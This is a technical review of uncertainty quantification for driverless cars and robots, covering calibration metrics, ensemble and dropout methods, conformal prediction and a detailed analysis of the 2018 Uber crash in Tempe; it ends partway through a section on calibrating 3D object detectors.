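# Uncertainty quantification for the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots

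## What uncertainty quantification measures and what safety requires of it

Uncertainty quantification means computing how wrong an estimate may be. The result can be a probability, an error bar or a set of possible values. It has become pressing for driverless cars and robots because so many of their estimates now come from neural networks, programs that learn from examples. A neural network returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of driving perception by engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, lists overconfident predictions among the basic safety flaws of such networks. If the confidence in each estimate were reliable, the machine could slow down, stop or call for help when it fell.

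### One pedestrian, three stages

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead. The car will reach her in under three seconds. The software in such a car typically works in stages. Perception turns camera images and lidar returns (distances measured by laser) into a list of objects, prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning picks a path and a speed.

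A perception system can miss a person, label her as something else, or put the box that marks her position in the wrong place. *The Road to Safety* lists the usual physical causes: sensor noise, distance, objects in the way, rain, fog, snow, and blocked or disturbed sensors. Training data also adds errors. Annotators often have only a few lidar points to draw a box around, so two similar, half-hidden people may get boxes of different sizes.

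Prediction inherits all of these uncertainties and amplifies some of them. If the box is off by about 10 centimetres in each frame, independently, and frames arrive a tenth of a second apart, a speed computed from two successive frames has a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, which is about walking pace. A tracker, the component that links detections over time, reduces the error by averaging over many frames, but this makes it slower to react when the pedestrian steps out. Her intention is also uncertain, since she may wait or cross, and measuring her position cannot determine which she will do. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes three ways of coping with upstream errors: passing the detector's internal features straight to the predictor, removing the tracker or building a path around it, and giving the predictor probabilities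 instead of single values.

The planner uses these probabilities to choose an action. The textbook rule, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out for AI decisions in general in *From Aleatoric to Epistemic*, is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose needless braking has a loss of 1, a collision has a loss of 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. Braking is then the better choice whenever the chance that the pedestrian steps out exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 200 but the predictor outputs 1 in 2,000, the car drives on even though the planner has applied its rule correctly. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) warn that planners that take uncertainty as an input are sensitive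 to such errors.

Some uncertainty does not affect the vehicle's plan. If the car is already stopping for a red light, it hardly matters whether a person at the kerb is 20 or 21 metres away. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) criticises most perception research for treating uncertainty as a property of the detector's output without addressing whether resolving it would change what the vehicle does.

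### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data would not remove it. If a parked van hides a pedestrian up to the shoulders, the image does not show where her feet are. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. A detector trained on summer streets may do badly at detecting someone in a long winter coat under an umbrella, and a few thousand winter images would help. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes epistemic uncertainty to the wrong network design, imperfectly learned parameters, and training examples drawn from different conditions than those met in use.

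The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters in practice because the remedies differ. Slowing down or fitting a better sensor helps with a hidden pedestrian, while collecting data helps with an unfamiliar one. *The Road to Safety* describes an experiment in which Phan and colleagues generated artificial street scenes and varied distance, occlusion, rain, cloud and puddles. With enough training data, epistemic uncertainty shrank, but aleatoric uncertainty stayed high for distant or hidden objects.

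The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. A person in dark clothes at night is close to pure noise for an ordinary camera but quite visible to a thermal one. *The Road to Safety* found that papers also define aleatoric uncertainty in two different ways, often without saying which they mean. Some define it as the error that the best possible predictor would still make, which nobody can compute because nobody has that predictor. Others define it as whatever uncertainty a given model treats as irreducible.

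### Calibration, coverage and distribution shift

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, detections given 90% confidence should be correct 90% of the time. The following example uses an invented detector that has marked 1,000 objects as pedestrians, at three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
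|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 percentage points. The first row matters most for planning. At a stated confidence of 95%, 30 of the 600 detections should be wrong, but 90 were.

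A detector can have a low calibration error without separating correct detections from incorrect ones. Of the 1,000 detections, 765 were correct, so a detector that assigned 76.5% confidence to every one would have an error of zero. For this reason, *The Road to Safety* recommends adding scoring rules, measures that also reward a model for putting high probability on what actually happened. The table also covers only what the detector found, so it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed altogether.

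Engineers can often correct a network's calibration after training. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. Engineers fit this number on held-out data. Scaling changes the network's confidence but not its ranking of the classes.

When the output is a set or a region, the matching notion is coverage, which is how often the set contains the true value. Coverage is usually averaged over all cases, which can hide poor coverage in some conditions. Suppose a system draws a region around each pedestrian's predicted position and is tested on 10,000 pedestrians. The region misses 19 of the 9,500 pedestrians in daytime cases and 80 of the 500 in nighttime cases, so coverage is 99% overall but 84% at night.

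Both properties also depend on where the test data came from. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or calibrated and those in which it is used, such as another city, another season or a dirty lens. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues noted in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) that a model calibrated on familiar data stops being calibrated on unfamiliar data. The main evidence is a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, in which the methods with the best calibration on ordinary test data were often not the best once the experimenters corrupted or replaced the inputs. A good calibration score on a validation set is therefore weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated on roads the set did not include.

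### The families of method

A variance head is an extra network output that predicts the size of the network's own error. Training makes this possible through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a true value y, a prediction f and a predicted variance σ², the loss on one example is

(y − f)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A large variance shrinks the first term but increases the second. For an error of fixed size, the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so training moves the extra output towards the typical error for similar inputs. The method needs only one network and one pass, but it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The extra output is also learned, so on an unfamiliar input it deserves no more trust than the prediction. Even on familiar inputs, one study of a lidar detector found that the predicted variances needed recalibration before they matched the real errors.

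Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network does not rely too heavily on a few of them. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on in use, runs the same image through the network several times, and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. The spread represents epistemic uncertainty, and an added variance head estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Feng and colleagues combined the two in a 3D detector tested on KITTI, a German driving dataset. Epistemic uncertainty rose on objects unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty followed distance and occlusion. Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra training, but ten passes take ten times the computation of one, which Arnez and colleagues judged a major obstacle for a vehicle with tight deadlines and limited hardware. Because the passes are variations on a single trained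 network, their outputs also tend to differ too little far from the training data.

Deep ensembles avoid this by training several networks separately, usually about five, from different random starting points. Each network outputs an estimate and a variance. The average of the variances gives the aleatoric part, and the variance of the estimates gives the epistemic part. Suppose five networks put a pedestrian at 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 metres, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. The aleatoric variance is 0.25 and the epistemic variance is 0.02, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from sensor noise. For the figure under the umbrella, the estimates might be 17, 19, 20, 20 and 24 metres. The epistemic variance rises to 5.2, and the overall standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2.3 metres. Gillis and Trappenberg treat ensembles as the standard for judging all other methods,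 but note that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the single networks are properly calibrated. Five networks also need five times the training, memory and computation of one. Some versions reduce this by sharing most of the network among the members, but sharing tends to remove the disagreement that the method depends on.

Single-pass methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty from one run of one network. Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class. In a common formulation with three classes, the uncertainty is 3 divided by the sum of 3 and the total evidence. Evidence of 27 for "pedestrian" and none for the others gives an uncertainty of 0.1 and a probability of 93% for "pedestrian". Evidence of 9 for each class also gives an uncertainty of 0.1, but with equal probabilities, which describes a familiar but ambiguous image. No evidence at all gives an uncertainty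 of 1. The basic design does not force the evidence towards zero on a strange input, so such networks can be overconfident there. Distance-based methods compare the network's internal representation of an input with those of the known classes, and density-based methods estimate how common such representations were in training. Both flag unfamiliar inputs, provided the network represents dissimilar inputs differently, which depends on details of its design and training. They are fast enough for driving. For example, CertainNet, a camera-based detector that uses a distance-based method, runs in real time.

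Set-valued methods output several possible answers instead of one. The best known, conformal prediction, uses errors on held-out data to build sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. It works on top of any model and adds almost no computation. The rate is guaranteed only on average over all cases, and only while new cases come from the same conditions as the held-out ones. Conformal prediction does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg list only the coverage of its sets, while He and colleagues classify it under data uncertainty. A smaller group of methods builds sets into the network itself. Random-set networks, for example, can assign belief to "medium or hard left turn" without dividing it between the two.

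Gillis and Trappenberg rate the main methods on cost, on how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, and on calibration.

| Method | Training cost | Running cost | Spotting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | one network | one pass per sample | medium | medium |
| Deep ensemble | one network per member | one pass per member | high | high |
| Evidential networks and relatives | one network | one pass | medium to high | medium |
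| Distance- and density-based methods | about one network | one pass | medium to high, or high | medium to high |
| Conformal prediction | held-out data | negligible | not rated | average coverage guaranteed without shift |

"High" here means comparable to deep ensembles on standard image-classification tests, such as distinguishing small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of house numbers. The ratings also pool studies that used different networks and datasets. They are a fair guide to which method to try first, but poor evidence of how a method will perform in driving situations such as a half-hidden pedestrian in the rain.

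### What the reviews of the field conclude

The most direct survey for driving is *Uncertainty Quantification for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), published in an IEEE journal. It compares Bayesian methods, ensembles and single deterministic networks on practicability, robustness, accuracy, scalability and efficiency. Bayesian methods put probabilities on the network's parameters, and Monte Carlo dropout is the popular approximation. The survey covers semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, depth estimation and end-to-end control, in which one network goes from image to steering.

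In the reviews, Monte Carlo dropout is the most popular method, but deep ensembles rate best for quality. Dropout is popular because it is easy to add, and it appeared in five of the twelve combinations of methods that Arnez and colleagues tabulated in 2020. Only deep ensembles were rated "good" for calibration without further adjustment, but they were also the only method rated high in both computation and memory use. *The Road to Safety* reports similar findings four years later, and most of its driving examples involve object detection and segmentation from cameras and lidar.

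Some of the clearest gains in that review come from work done before the vehicle drives. Haussmann and colleagues used an ensemble of eight detectors to choose which unlabelled images to send to annotators. At night, the images chosen this way improved pedestrian detection three times as much as manually selected images did, and bicycle detection 4.4 times as much. For this purpose, uncertainty only has to rank images by how much the model would learn from them. It is much harder to produce uncertainty estimates for a planner, because the values themselves must be accurate.

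The reviews largely agree on the gaps. *The Road to Safety* lists conflicting definitions, a shortage of methods that run in real time, little work on calibration for driving perception, and little study of how to detect unfamiliar inputs in driving, especially with lidar. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) cite the IEEE review for a more basic problem, the field's lack of reference labels for uncertainty, agreed evaluation criteria and robust benchmarks. An annotator can mark where a pedestrian stood, but not how uncertain a good detector should have been about that position. Manchingal and colleagues add their own criticism that uncertainty mostly serves as a diagnostic figure and rarely reaches control or planning.

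One paper connected a neural network's uncertainty to the throttle of a student racing car. A random-set network classified the track ahead into seven shapes, from straight to hard right, and was correct on 76% of test images, compared with 68% for an ordinary network. As the entropy of its output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) rose from 2.2 to 2.6, the software cut the requested speed in steps to 90, 80 and 60%, and then to zero. On a regular lap, the car slowed mainly at tight or ambiguous bends. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it repeatedly slowed almost to a stop. These tests show that the car can adjust its speed in response to uncertainty, but the paper does not relate any of the entropy thresholds to a tolerable rate of leaving the track.

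The gap is even wider for robots. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) reports that these robots often have no estimate of confidence in their decisions, and that existing methods don't capture how uncertainty builds up over a long task. The review includes the Kalman filter, the classic tool for tracking position, in this criticism. That seems too strong, since the filter widens its error estimate with every step it predicts ahead, although it leaves out error in its own model of the motion.

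Software engineers use "uncertainty" in yet another sense. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Khan, Beena and colleagues surveyed 186 studies of machines that join software to physical processes. The largest category was uncertainty about safety and specifications, ahead of uncertainty in the environment or the model. These studies are mostly about whether anyone can show that the system is safe, and a well-calibrated detector provides only part of the evidence for that.

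### Percentages and failures per hour

Research on uncertainty usually reports confidence or coverage levels of 90 to 99%. Safety requirements set very small limits on dangerous failures per hour or per mile, for example one in ten million hours. These figures can't be compared directly, because the percentage is a share of predictions and the limit is a rate over time or distance. A 99% level therefore doesn't show that a method misses the example limit by a factor of a hundred thousand.

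Converting an error rate per frame into errors per hour is not enough to assess safety, because the effect of the errors also depends on when they occur. A detector running at ten frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour, and at an error rate of 1% it gets 360 of them wrong. The tracker smooths over these errors if they are scattered, but at the same error rate the detector could miss a pedestrian for 36 seconds if they are consecutive.

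Encounters are a better unit. Suppose the car meets 20 pedestrians an hour who might cross its path, and its predicted region fails to contain one in a hundred of them. The rate of dangerous failures is then

20 × 0.01 × h

where h is the share of those misses that end in danger. Many will not, because the pedestrian steps back, the planner has left room, or a separate emergency brake reacts. To stay within one dangerous failure in ten million hours, h must be below one in two million. Coverage studies measure the 0.01. They do not measure h, which depends on the rest of the vehicle, on its speed and on the street. Nor are the two numbers independent. The region is most likely to fail at night or in heavy rain, when a brake that relies on the same cameras is likely to fail too.

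Higher coverage levels are harder to verify. At 99.99% coverage, a test on 10,000 pedestrians should produce about one miss, so a test with no misses would not distinguish 99.99% from 99.999%. Showing by driving, with 95% confidence, that the rate of dangerous failures is below the hourly limit of one in ten million would take about 30 million hours without such a failure, which is more than 3,000 years for a single vehicle. Higher coverage also requires larger regions. At some level, the region around a pedestrian at the kerb includes the car's own lane, and a planner that must keep the car out of that region has to stop it.

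## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with sensors and software from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. The software had been driving for 19 minutes, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lights, but had no crosswalk at that point. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

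### From detection to impact

The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to detect objects and classified each one as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. The class determined the object's assumed goal. For example, the assumed goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane. The software then predicted paths from the goal and the tracking history, the list of the object's earlier positions.

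The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two software rules that proved critical. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The software also assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Class | Predicted path |
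|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | 72 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | 72 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 72 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 72 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 70 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
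| 1.2 | 70 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 | bicycle | fully in the car's lane |

Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead when the radar first detected her. She was walking from the car's left to its right at roughly 1.5 metres per second, judging by the distances in the NTSB's account. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. It then planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

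Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this wait because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. No sound alerted the operator when the wait began.

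After the wait, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

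### Classification, tracking and braking

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it changed its classification of her at least seven times in about four seconds. In one passage the NTSB attributes the failure to recognize her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, but elsewhere it found that the software could identify pedestrians anywhere and assigned them no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The second account fits the described design better. It also means that a correct label alone would not have been enough to predict her crossing, because away from a crosswalk the software could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed motion, and only while the label "pedestrian" persisted.

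The tracking failure was a separate problem. Herzberg's position was never in serious doubt, and her steady movement across the road was the best available evidence of where she was going. Each time the system changed her label, the predictor could no longer use that evidence. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the goal attached to it wrongly shifted her predicted path toward travel along the left lane.

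The planner, for its part, had no response suited to an uncertain object. The alternating labels were themselves a sign of trouble, but nothing in the design turned them into a lower speed. (The slight slowing in the table began because the car was approaching a right turn.)

Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit of 7 m/s², but impact was only 1.2 seconds away. Stopping within both limits took about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. The Volvo could brake harder than these limits allowed. Tempe police put its average deceleration on that road at 0.92 g, enough to stop from 70 km/h in about 21 metres, and about 22 metres remained when the emergency began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car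 might still have hit her, but far more slowly.

Removing only the one-second wait would have changed much less. The software could not avoid the collision within its limits, so it would have started the alert and the gradual slowdown one second earlier.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the inattention of the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads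 guilty* (2023).

The NTSB also held Uber responsible for relying on Vasquez. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often, an effect known as automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

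Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for such pedestrians. But its software could not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged a similar crossing on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed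 sharply before hitting it.

The NTSB listed several contributing causes, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will misclassify things, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it, which in Tempe consisted of one distracted operator.

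### Passing uncertainty from one module to the next

The year before the crash, McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that driving software should not turn uncertain perceptions into firm labels. They reasoned that modules can each meet their own error tolerance and still fail together, because one module's mistake becomes the next one's input. They cited a fatal crash in which, by their account, an assisted-driving system confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that each module should output its uncertainty and accept the uncertainty of the module before it, and that only the final command to the car has to be a firm choice.

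They illustrated this with a car approaching a junction where an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across its path. The perception system fails to detect the vehicle's indicator and misjudges its lane. If it passes on only its best guess, the predictor receives no sign of a turn. If it passes on probabilities, the predictor can calculate the chance that the vehicle will turn, and the planner can slow the car down even though the best guess is wrong.

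McAllister and colleagues recommended using Bayesian methods in every module to produce the probabilities, with Monte Carlo dropout as a practical approximation. They doubted that uncertainties from ensembles could be combined meaningfully across modules.

The paper was a proposal and included no driving experiment. Its authors knew of no work on predictors that accept uncertain inputs. They suggested mapping where objects may be in the next few seconds, with each object weighted by the probability that it exists and spread out according to the uncertainty in its position. They expected this map to be very hard to compute in real time. They also warned that approximate Bayesian methods can understate uncertainty, and that small errors from many approximations can accumulate along the chain.

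### Class probabilities on the Tempe timeline

Suppose that, 4.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software had kept a single track for Herzberg with four probabilities: 55% vehicle, 25% other, 10% bicycle and 10% pedestrian. These numbers are invented, since the NTSB's tables list only the class the software assigned at each moment. Suppose also that only the pedestrian model allowed for crossing the road, and that it gave a 90% chance of crossing to someone moving sideways at walking pace. The chance that she would enter the car's lane is then 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%. With the losses used earlier for the pedestrian at the kerb, a chance above about 0.1% justifies braking.

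Gentle braking at that point, at 2 m/s², would have brought the car to the crossing point more than a second later and at a little over 30 km/h. By then Herzberg would have walked about another two metres, perhaps enough to clear the car. Using probabilities would also have removed the trigger for discarding her tracking history, since a rise in the bicycle probability from 40% to 60% is no reason to treat the object as new.

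However, if the classifier had given "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01%, the same calculation would have produced a crossing chance of 0.009%, and the car would have driven on. A network's confidence is least reliable on inputs that were unusual in its training data, and a person walking beside a bicycle at night may well have been one. If the pedestrian model had ruled out crossing outside a crosswalk, even a 100% probability of "pedestrian" would not have helped.

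A simpler remedy than class probabilities was to keep Herzberg's past positions and extrapolate them, however the system classified her. With position errors of 10 centimetres per frame and ten frames a second, one second of uninterrupted tracking gives a speed accurate to about 0.1 metres per second, and Herzberg was moving sideways at about 1.5 metres per second. A predictor that extrapolated her positions would have predicted that she would enter the car's path several seconds before impact. The crash is therefore strong evidence against discarding information between modules, but weaker evidence for the full Bayesian design that McAllister and colleagues proposed.

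Better probability estimates would not have lifted the braking limits, switched the Volvo's emergency brake back on or made the operator watch the road. They could also have increased the false alarms that led Uber to suppress braking, because a planner that brakes for every 0.1% chance of a collision will brake very often unless those estimates are accurate.

Researchers have since built parts of the proposed chain. The predictor in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) takes class probabilities instead of only the most likely class. It handles misclassified objects better, without losing overall accuracy or adding computational complexity. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021), which cites the Tempe investigation and the 2017 proposal, likewise gives its predictor the uncertainty in an object's position and motion.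 Shah and colleagues have passed class probabilities through to a planner in simulated traffic.

To limit computation, *Not All Uncertainty Matters* samples plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much better the plan would be if the car knew which was true. In Tempe, it would have mattered little whether the object was a parked vehicle or an unknown static one, but a great deal whether it was a pedestrian. However, *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that recent end-to-end planners that use uncertainty still overlook uncertainty in perception.

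### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles (40 kilometres) an hour. By then it had changed each part of the software that failed in Tempe:

- The predictor kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
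- The software no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, so that reaching 7 m/s² took 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on during autonomous driving, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's command should take priority.

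The NTSB describes no change that passed class probabilities to the predictor or the planner. Uber reran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the fixes worked on the crash that had exposed the faults, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only at the lower test speed, where the car has more time to resolve a doubtful detection.

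Uber went back to two people per car, added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department. The NTSB recommended that it also complete a formal safety management system, which Uber expected to take four to five years. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles. In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB lists the recommendation as closed on 26 April 2024.

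## Calibrating a 3D object detector for driving

The Tempe example used invented class probabilities. A planner could rely on a real detector's probabilities only if they were calibrated. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration error of two modern detectors and compared methods for reducing it, first on ordinary driving data and then on data with simulated bad weather and sensor faults.

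The researchers, based at RWTH Aachen University, used nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. It contains images from six cameras, lidar and radar data, and labelled 3D boxes for ten classes of object, from cars to traffic cones. One of the two detectors, PETR, uses only the camera images. The other uses lidar data, processed by an encoder named SECOND, and otherwise has the same design.

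### Boxes with error bars

Both detectors start from 900 object queries, each a learned list of numbers that represents one possible object. The network refines the queries layer by layer by comparing them with the sensor data. Small output networks then convert each final query, a list of 256 numbers, into class scores and a box with a centre, a size, a heading and a velocity.

A variance head adds an error estimate for each centre coordinate, each dimension and the heading. It is trained with the loss given earlier for variance heads, but it outputs the logarithm of the variance so that the variance is always positive. If one coordinate of a car's predicted centre is off by 0.5 metres, the loss is −0.19 for a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 metres, 0.72 for 2 metres and 10.2 for 0.1 metres. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence far more than caution. For the heading, the researchers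 instead used a bell curve wrapped around a circle, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are nearly the same direction.

They checked the error bars with the miscalibration area. This measure takes the gap between the share of true values an interval should contain and the share it does contain, and averages that gap over all levels from 0 to 100%. If real errors are twice as large as the stated standard deviation, an interval meant to contain 68% of true values contains only about 38%. The worst possible score is 50%.

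For object centres, the camera detector's variance head scored 4.4%. Dividing the variances by a number fitted for each class reduced this to 1.7%. A much cruder method ignored the variance head and made the variance a linear function of the object's distance, again fitted for each class. It scored 2.4%, so error bars on ordinary data can be right on average while containing little information about the individual detection. The gap between the two methods was wider on corrupted images, where the distance rule scored 7.4% and the rescaled variance head scored 3.8%.

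### Measuring the calibration of detections

The usual measure for class confidence is the detection expected calibration error, which *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced. It compares confidence with precision, the share of detections that match a labelled object. In this study, a detection matches if its centre lies within 2 metres of the labelled centre. In the following invented example, a detector has output 1,000 boxes for cars, grouped into three bins.

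| Average confidence | Detections | Matches | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 48 | 6% | 4 points |
| 50% | 150 | 60 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The error is 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 5.7 percentage points. Most of the weight in this average goes to boxes that the vehicle would probably ignore. If the engineers discard everything below 30% confidence, 200 boxes remain and the error rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 points, even though the detector has not changed. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this concentration of detections near zero confidence as a drawback of the measure.

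The ranking of methods can even depend on the threshold. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) re-examined Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training. It did better than temperature scaling at the customary threshold of 30% but worse at all the others they tried. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged the error over twelve thresholds, from 5 to 60%, rather than choosing one. They also computed the error separately for each class before averaging, so that a rare class counts as much as cars.

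They also reported a stricter measure, the location-aware calibration error, which compares confidence with how well the detector placed the box. A detection one metre from the true centre counts as half right, so its confidence should be 50%. A detector can't generally satisfy both measures. When Kuzucu and colleagues tuned a 2D detector for the ordinary error, that error fell from 12.8 to 0.9 points, but a location-aware error rose from 13.2 to 16.3.

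### Correcting confidence after training

Longer training often makes miscalibration worse. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues found that image classifiers and language models were best calibrated early in training, and that further training added little accuracy but made them much more overconfident. Engineers therefore usually correct a model's confidence after training, using a function fitted on held-out data.

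Temperature scaling cannot fully correct a detector that is overconfident at every level, because these detectors convert the score for each class into a probability with a sigmoid function. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%, but leaves 50% unchanged and raises 30% to 40%. Platt scaling also shifts the scores by a constant, which can lower confidences of 50% and below.

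Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected confidence never falls as the raw confidence rises. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes the standard algorithm. The algorithm sorts the detections by confidence, marks each one 1 if correct and 0 if not, and averages neighbouring groups wherever their values fall as confidence rises. For example, five detections might have confidences of 20, 40, 60, 70 and 90% and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from the second detection to the third, so both become 50%, and the corrected confidences are 0, 50, 50, 100 and 100%.

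Here the method produced a confidence of 100% from only two correct detections, which shows how easily it overfits small samples. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) recommends Platt scaling when data are scarce because it fits only two numbers. For the lidar detector at one threshold, isotonic regression with a separate curve for each class fitted 1,364 numbers, compared with 20 for Platt scaling.

The held-out data must also resemble the data the detector will process in use. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to a detector of everyday objects. Before calibration, the error was 12.8 points. It fell to 1.3 when the calibration images came from the same dataset as the test images, but rose to 14.2 when they came from another dataset.

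### Adjusting for unfamiliar objects

An ordinary calibrator applies the same correction in fog as in sunshine. Beemelmanns and colleagues made the correction depend on how familiar each detection is. They collected the detector's final query, a vector of 256 numbers, for each correct detection in the training data. For each class, they then trained a normalising flow, a network that estimates how densely these queries lie around a given point. A new detection has high density if its query resembles those of many correctly detected objects. They express that density as d, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the calibration data.

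In the temperature version, the corrected temperature is

T × (1 + 0.2 tanh(s·d))

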